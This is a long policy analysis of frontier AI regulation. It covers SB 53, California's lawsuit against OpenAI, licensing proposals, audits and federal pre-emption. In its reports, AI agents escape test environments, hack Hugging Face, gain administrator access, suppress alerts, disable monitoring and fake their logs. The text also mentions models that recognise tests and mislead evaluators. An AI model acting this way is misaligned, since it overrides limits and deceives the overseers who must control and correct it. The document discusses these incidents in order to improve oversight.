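These differences could change Dunmore's decision. Suppose it could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, without the tests it had promised, and thought it had a 10 percent chance of being caught. Under SB 53, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000. With the maximum European fine, the expected fine would be $60 million, more than Dunmore would gain. Actual fines may be well below the maximum, but Dunmore would find it much harder to treat the European fine as an ordinary business expense.

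The European Commission has had these powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a company that refuses a request for information, answers it misleadingly, or denies officials access to a model they want to evaluate. California's Attorney General can issue a subpoena but has to ask a court to enforce it if the company resists. The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced any fines under the general-purpose rules.

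### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued under two laws, according to the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law, a section of the Civil Code, covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. The caption does not cite SB 53.

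SB 53 could still matter in the case, because a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like SB 53's rule that a developer must follow its framework. But press accounts of the suit don't mention a claim that OpenAI violated SB 53.

The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta calls "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes a June incident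 in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, return any money or property it obtained improperly, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

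The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how courts count violations. If a judge treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law at $1,250 each.

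A court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine, because it could change how the company tests its models. SB 53 doesn't mention such orders, which may be one reason Bonta chose the older laws.

The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta argues that unsafe testing benefits society too little to justify the risk it creates for companies, government bodies and people online. California won a similar argument in 2017, when an appeal court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 a judge rejected nuisance claims by several California local governments against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI could point out that the lead paint had already poisoned children, while much of the danger in this case comes from what its agents might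 do in the future.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He described the company's response to the attack as "extensive and transparent". OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

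Pusateri is right that the problem goes beyond OpenAI. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a company can't usually defend a dangerous practice just by showing that its competitors do the same.

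Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups filed a separate case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at more than one company, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

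Private groups can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and they can sue only if the conduct cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court made that requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it held that an organisation could count staff time diverted to respond to a threat to its mission. The groups may be able to make that argument, but they would still have to persuade a judge to stop work at several of the world's largest companies.

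No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law. The state's claims about what happened and about the company's culture are allegations that OpenAI can dispute.

### Eighty incidents, of which 27 were public

According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are correct and count the same kind of event, the public didn't know about at least 53 of them.

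According to IBTimes UK, the 80 incidents are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody, and OpenAI may have used a narrower definition when it decided what to publish. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His wording could suggest that the others were equally serious, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether they were.

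Even so, the investigation produced an important number that SB 53 had not. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The complaint doesn't specify whether OpenAI gave the figure in response to the subpoena or in another exchange with the office. Either way, the company was answering investigators who already suspected something was wrong and could go to court if it didn't cooperate.

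SB 53 probably would not have produced the same figure, because a loss of control generally counts as an incident only if it hurts someone, and Cal OES keeps the reports confidential. The public learned the figure because Bonta put it in a lawsuit.

Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents. His office told the Los Angeles Times that it couldn't establish the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

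A subpoena therefore works better when officials already know what to ask for. If OpenAI had been required to keep and publish a simple count of its losses of control, investigators could have requested the records of each one by date. Without a list, they have to ask the company to describe every incident and trust its answer.

### Published safety claims as evidence

OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that the company knew its precautions were inadequate and that these assurances therefore misled customers and the public. The assurances support the state's case even if no law required OpenAI to make them or to meet a particular safety standard.

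SB 53 has its own ban on misleading statements, but it excuses some made reasonably and in good faith. Under the fraud part of the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that the company intended to deceive. A developer with good reason to believe its own safety claim could therefore have a defence under SB 53 and still lose under the older law if the claim was misleading.

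The state would have more difficulty basing a claim on what OpenAI left out. Silence generally counts as this kind of deception only if the missing fact contradicts something the company has said or the company had a duty to disclose it. OpenAI could argue that it never claimed to have published every loss of control. Bonta would have a stronger argument if he could show that OpenAI promised constant oversight while its agents were escaping unnoticed.

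These lawsuits help readers of safety frameworks by making false safety claims riskier to publish, but they also give companies another reason to be vague. If Dunmore writes that a person reviews every alert from its monitoring software within an hour, a plaintiff could use the company's logs to prove the claim false. Harrow can write in its framework that it takes monitoring seriously and still comply with SB 53, and a court would probably treat that sentence as ordinary promotion.

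Disclosing safety problems can also expose a company to legal risk. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. Bonta cited both in the lawsuit, according to the Associated Press. A judge might reasonably treat them as evidence that the danger continues, but lawyers at other companies will notice that OpenAI's own publications were used against it.

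Other states can use the same approach without passing an AI law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows that Alabama began investigating OpenAI in August under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused harm through its conversations with users, for example by encouraging paranoia or suicide.

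### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them, and American courts apply it to companies too. When a law compels speech, judges often require the government to prove that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. Few laws survive this test, known as strict scrutiny.

Courts are more lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose facts. The main precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Under the Zauderer test, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells,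 as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate public interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, challenged it in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A federal trial judge applied the Zauderer test and refused to suspend the law, but in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed. It found that the reports would force X to reveal its opinions on politically contentious subjects and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. California settled in February 2025, agreed not to enforce the disputed requirements, and paid about $345,000 towards X's legal costs.

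Another Ninth Circuit decision from 2024 may be a closer precedent for SB 53. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court considered a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. It held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it made companies give opinions about potential harms. SB 53 also makes companies assess and describe potential harms.

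A court would probably treat some of SB 53's duties differently from others. Dunmore could hardly object to publishing its model's release date or supported languages. In its virus trial, 10 of 50 volunteers produced a workable plan, and Dunmore would also struggle to argue that this result is an opinion. It would have a better case against having to explain whether the result amounts to a catastrophic risk, since experts disagree about how to judge such risks.

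California could reply that SB 53 covers the safety of a company's own product, not the company's views on what other people should be allowed to say. Preventing mass deaths is also about as compelling as a state interest can be. SB 53 therefore looks easier to defend than the social media law, though the *NetChoice* decision makes the requirement to disclose risk assessments more vulnerable than the requirement to disclose basic facts.

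Legislators have a legal reason to ask for numbers. A rule that required Dunmore to publish how many volunteers succeeded would probably be easier to defend under Zauderer than one that required a paragraph about its approach to biological risk, and it would be more useful to readers.

### xAI's case over training data

Requiring developers to disclose specific facts can create a separate problem if those facts reveal trade secrets. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) explains. xAI sued to block the law in late December 2025, arguing that it compelled speech, was too vague, and took the company's property without compensation by forcing it to reveal valuable information about its datasets.

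In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit continued. He was not convinced that the company was likely to win, and found that it had described its supposed trade secrets too generally. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The property argument is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013 because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and AB 2013 has no such exception. No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. Developers may see little reason to bring one while they can satisfy the law with fairly general documents. If California required detailed test results, companies would have more reason to sue.

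### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws by passing a federal law that conflicts with them or forbids states to regulate a subject. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the proposal failed in July. Republican leaders then tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta and 35 other attorneys general opposed this in a letter that November, arguing that states needed to be able to use their existing laws and write new ones (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out.

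President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

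The order did not cancel SB 53, because a president can't override a state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The task force could argue in court that a state law interferes too much with trade between states, since a developer can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

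In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a law that would pre-empt state rules on AI development. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over the state's law on discrimination by AI systems. That dispute concerned how companies use AI to make decisions about people, such as hiring, and a ruling would not necessarily affect SB 53.

States continued to pass frontier AI laws anyway, including New York's revised RAISE Act in March 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 in July. SB 53 was still in force on 18 November, when Newsom proposed to expand it.

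The White House outline would have let states keep enforcing general laws, including those against fraud. If Congress adopted that approach, California might lose SB 53 but still be able to sue OpenAI for unfair competition. The state would then have fewer published safety claims to compare with the company's conduct, because developers could stop publishing them.

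## The case for requiring approval before release

Fines and lawsuits usually reach a developer after its model has already done damage. Supporters of licensing think this is too late for some kinds of damage, and that somebody outside the company should be able to refuse permission beforehand. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can undo some of the harms an AI model could cause, such as the spread of an engineered virus.
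2. These harms can happen before anyone has read a disclosure and acted on it.
3. Most of the victims would be outside the company, so the company wouldn't bear most of the cost.
4. A company in a race with its rivals gains by taking the risk, even if its managers would rather wait.
5. A public authority could identify enough of the dangerous models in advance to justify delaying the safe ones.
6. Developers of the most powerful models should therefore need permission before they release them.

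Most of these premises are fairly easy to accept. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, for example, it argued that competition puts a company that waits at a disadvantage. The premise that an authority could tell which models are dangerous is much less certain, and the best objections to licensing address it.

### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for licensing. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

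The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" describes three problems with regulating advanced AI models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software. Safeguards are unreliable because attackers keep looking for ways around them. Abilities also spread quickly. For example, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

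Anderljung and colleagues considered two kinds of licence. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a model widely, and would get one by showing that it met set safety standards. It might also need a development licence to train the model, because models can be stolen before release and companies use them internally. American rules on dangerous germs work somewhat like a development licence. Most people who hold certain germs or toxins must register, assess their security and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

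The argument for development licences looks stronger after the attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI agents that carried it out were running in an internal test, so a licence that covered only release would not have stopped them. A development licence could have required OpenAI to show that its test environment was secure.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They worried it would be excessive for the models of 2023. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents had made the danger clear. It asked for binding government standards and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The evidence is stronger than it was in 2023, but *Anthropic Proposes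 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident disclosed by a leading developer has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage.

### What disclosure can't do when everyone obeys

Suppose Dunmore complies fully with SB 53. On 1 June it releases a model and reports that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that its filters block most but not all attempts.

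SB 53 lets Dunmore publish the report and release the model at the same time, so nobody can use the report to stop the release. A licensing authority could refuse permission, which is the clearest advantage of licensing.

Dunmore also can't report a danger it hasn't found. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, ten members of the House of Representatives pointed out that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An authority that only read Dunmore's paperwork would miss the same dangers as Dunmore. If the authority ran its own tests, it might find some of them, though a model that can recognise a test could mislead the authority as well as the company.

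Developers abroad are a problem for both approaches. California has little power over a foreign company with no business or assets in the United States. A federal licensing law could keep American businesses from selling or using that company's model, but it couldn't stop the company from training the model or criminals from downloading it. If licensing slowed American developers while foreign ones continued, it might reduce the share of leading models that American rules cover.

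Published weights are even harder to control after release, because once Dunmore posts them online, anyone can keep a copy, and no later report or order will get the copies back. A licensing requirement couldn't recall them either, but it could prevent Dunmore from posting them. If customers can reach a model only through Dunmore's own computers, the company can switch it off when something goes wrong. The case for prior approval therefore seems strongest for models whose weights a developer plans to publish.

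Finally, disclosure doesn't compensate victims, who would have to sue Dunmore under ordinary liability law. Licensing wouldn't compensate them either, unless the authority made insurance a condition. Official approval can even leave victims worse off. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe.

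### Proposals in Congress

The current proposal closest to licensing is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

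A developer could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but it could also deploy if the government missed its deadline. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but the models that take longest to understand would be the most likely to be released unreviewed.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, from July, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the resulting guidance. This isn't licensing because, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers wouldn't need the government's approval or have to fix what the NSA found. If the NSA told Dunmore on day 20 that its filters were useless, Dunmore could still release the model on day 21.

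Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, would use independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This would be licensing in practice if a failed audit blocked release.

Other proposals let a developer release its model unless the government objects. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary send government testers and demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's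 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The House's FRONTIER Act would license independent assessors rather than developers and add an emergency power to suspend dangerous work, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

None of these proposals is law. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a 2024 Senate bill that lapsed would have created a federal office to review models for national security risks and prohibited deploying risky ones. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily share models with the government for up to 30 days, but the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Hoover Institution calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump withdrew. Democrats will control Congress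 from January 2027, but Trump opposes anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A licensing law therefore looks unlikely while he is president.

### What a licensing authority needs

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work in practice. Two of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later worked on the California report that recommended disclosure. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing needs a dedicated agency and either clear criteria for who qualifies or standards for testing models before release. These would take months or years to establish. Licensing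 might also hinder useful safety research and concentrate the market by burdening smaller developers most.

The summary adds that many of these concerns apply to the other three approaches too. That is fair, but mistakes do more harm under licensing. If Dunmore publishes the result of a bad test, readers get a misleading number, whereas an authority that relies on the same test might keep a safe model off the market, or give a dangerous one official approval that makes customers less careful.

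Standards can also go out of date. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post on an online forum, describes a fictional safety researcher who wants to keep investigating a model that has passed the standard checks. She says everyone knows the official tests are obsolete, but her manager tells her that her job is to get models through them. The problem is plausible. Anderljung and colleagues had similar worries about outdated rules and burdens on safety research, and wanted technically informed processes to keep the requirements current.

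Staffing would also be difficult. The EU's AI Office has struggled to hire enough experts, even though it doesn't have to approve each model by a deadline. The NSA at least has security clearances and experience with cyberattacks, and Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the clearances and capacity to replace the agency. But expertise in hacking doesn't make an agency good at judging biological risks or predicting whether a model will deceive its developer.

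Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. An approval rule would also make access depend on government permission. It should disrupt customers less, because it would delay new models instead of interrupting ones already in use, but customers would still have to wait. The delay could also affect safety if, for example, hospitals and water utilities had to wait for a new model that is good at finding software flaws.

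### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

The United States began requiring drug companies to prove safety before sale after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. No law had required the manufacturer to test it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. California is in a somewhat similar position if it has to rely on a misleading statement to act against a dangerous model.

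The 1938 law that followed had a deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act. A company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide was later found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, while the United States had only a few cases. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval.

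Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market without a test showing that it harmed unborn children, because the company had to prove the drug was safe. An AI authority could also withhold approval without perfect tests, but only if a missed review deadline didn't count as approval.

Drug regulators also make mistakes, both by approving harmful drugs and by taking too long to approve good ones. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks. By then millions of people had taken it. FDA officials also have an incentive to be too slow, because they can expect blame for approving a harmful drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it would have saved them.

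AI developers have no test as reliable as a large randomized clinical trial. A drug also stays the same after approval, while developers keep modifying their models. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, by which time a leading AI model might be obsolete.

Aircraft certification is a better comparison for the problem of expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new plane, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf, as Boeing employees did for the 737 MAX.

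Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The company first planned to let the software move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change. The agency certified the plane in 2017, and the software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived those FAA staff.

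The FAA could withhold approval, a power that Cal OES and California's Attorney General lack under SB 53, but it used that power badly because the applicant controlled the information. An AI licensing authority would face a similar problem, since the developer would know far more about a model than the officials reviewing it. The bills that give the NSA direct access to models would help, but the agency would still depend on the developer to explain how it trained the model and which results had worried its staff.

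Still, the 737 MAX is an exception in a very safe industry. No crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Certification can't explain all of that record, because pilot training, air traffic control and incident reporting also improved. But the record makes it hard to argue that prior approval is useless whenever the regulator knows less than the manufacturer.

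### When waiting is worth the cost

Suppose a government review delays Dunmore's model by 60 days. Dunmore loses $50 million in profit for each month of delay, and its customers lose another $50 million in benefits, so the wait costs $200 million. The review also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly holding up a safe model for six more months, at a cost of $600 million. This adds $60 million to the expected cost, bringing it to $260 million.

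The review's benefit is the chance that the model would cause a disaster despite Dunmore's own precautions, multiplied by the chance that the review would prevent it and by the damage the disaster would do.

| Chance of disaster without review | Damage | Chance that review prevents it | Expected damage prevented | Worth $260 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | 50% | $50 million | No |
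| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 50% | $500 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 10% | $100 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | 50% | $500 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 50% | $5 million | No |

If a disaster would cause $100 billion in damage and review prevents half of such disasters, waiting for approval is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 190. For a disaster at SB 53's threshold of $1 billion, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. Prior approval therefore makes sense only for disasters much larger than that threshold.

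The example also shows why Dunmore might not wait voluntarily. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the damage would be $100 billion, and Dunmore could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. A review that halved that chance would save the company an expected $100 million. But Dunmore's share of the cost of waiting would be $130 million, so it would lose $30 million by agreeing to the review, even though society as a whole would gain $240 million.

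The chance of disaster matters more than the quality of the tests. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and the damage would be $100 billion, even a perfect review would prevent only $100 million of expected damage, while the 60-day wait alone would cost $200 million. Dunmore could probably estimate the cost of waiting to within a factor of two or three. But two well-informed experts might put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

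A 60-day review of a single model won't settle that disagreement. Better incident reports and comparable test results from many models could narrow it, and a licensing authority would need the same information to design its tests. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers expect many governments to want to know that a model has had suitable safety tests before they allow its deployment. Until those tests exist, the case for compulsory approval is strongest for models that could cause far more than $1 billion in damage and that nobody could withdraw after release.

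## Adding audits, state standards and shutdown powers

A legislature can go further than SB 53 without requiring a licence. It can make developers register, hire auditors or meet state standards, and it can let officials stop a dangerous model in an emergency. New York, Illinois and California have each enacted or proposed some of these measures.

How close a measure comes to licensing depends on whether Dunmore may go ahead with its model if the verifier or the state hasn't responded, and whether it may do so if they have refused. Under a licence, Dunmore may not go ahead in either case.

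### Registration

From 1 January 2027, New York's registration rule bars large developers from operating unless they have filed a disclosure statement. But officials can't reject the statement on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous, so Dunmore can release its model once it has filed and paid.

Registration would come closer to licensing if officials could suspend it for unsafe conduct. Dunmore could still start without approval, but it could lose the right to continue.

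### Voluntary verification in California

Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence. Its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

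A safety assessment and a compliance audit can reach different conclusions about the same company. A verification organization could conclude that Harrow's safeguards, which failed in 40 of 1,000 attempts, were too weak. An auditor who checked only whether Harrow had followed its own framework might find nothing wrong, because Harrow had promised only "appropriate mitigations".

Neither law requires a developer to hire a verification organization. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes these organizations as making recommendations about the risks they find, so Dunmore could receive an assessment that found serious risks and still release its model. A January version of SB 813 would also have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

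AB 1405 could become more important if another law required audits. An early version set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company could ignore what its auditor finds.

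### How an audit works

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor needs something to measure the company against. Dunmore's framework, for example, sets a limit of fewer than 10 successful attacks on its safeguards in 1,000 attempts. The auditor would check that the testers made 1,000 attempts, that they tested the version customers received, and that managers saw the result before approving the release.

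The auditor could then repeat part of the test. If 4 of 100 new attempts succeeded, Dunmore's claim would look doubtful, because safeguards that fail 1 percent of the time would fail 4 or more times in only about 2 percent of such tests.

Small samples usually miss rare events. Suppose Dunmore's agents do 200,000 test tasks in a month and escape from the test environment twice. An auditor who read 300 randomly chosen logs would have a 0.3 percent chance of seeing at least one of the escapes. To find them, the auditor would need to search all the logs and talk to staff without their managers present. Agents can also fake their logs, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face, so the auditor would need records that the agents couldn't alter, such as a separate log of network traffic.

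The auditor also needs access to the model, including a version with the filters switched off, to see what an attacker could get by defeating them. This access creates a security risk, which Dunmore could reduce by having the auditor work on Dunmore's computers instead of taking a copy away.

A company that can refuse access can decide what an auditor learns. OpenAI set limits on the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May fell outside them. A legal right of access would have let the two organizations examine that activity.

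Even a thorough audit may come too late. If Dunmore releases a model in June and the auditor reports the following March, customers will have used the model for nine months. The audit could give officials evidence of a broken promise, but it couldn't prevent the release.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If Dunmore chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor could lose a customer by writing a harsh report. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. An auditor that charges nothing still depends on the company for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

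There is good evidence from another industry that changing who hires the auditor can help. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had independent engineers recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

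The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that assigning auditors alone would be enough. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is safe.

California's November report recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. According to CalMatters, it also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. A proposed surcharge on auditors' fees would do less to make auditors independent, because the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing programme, and developers would still pay the auditors.

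Both remedies need enough auditors. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the state's plan but warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth. If only three organizations could test a model for biological risks, officials would be reluctant to revoke any of their licences.

### California's November report

Newsom's September order asked two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including outside evaluators at AI companies and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Some of what he asked for had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

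He released the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Its recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them.

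Its most important recommendation is probably that the state set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, instead of leaving each developer to choose its own. The governor's summary says all AI companies would have to meet them, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models.

State standards could remove the advantage that Harrow gets from vague promises. If the state required that safeguards fail in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, Harrow's failure rate of 4 percent would break the rule as clearly as Dunmore's. Officials might struggle to choose the right threshold for biological risks, but they could start with internal audits and risk committees.

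Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously, and give the state their unredacted findings. Wiblin adds that developers would have to prove they complied, so a verifier who couldn't get a clear answer wouldn't have to prove a violation.

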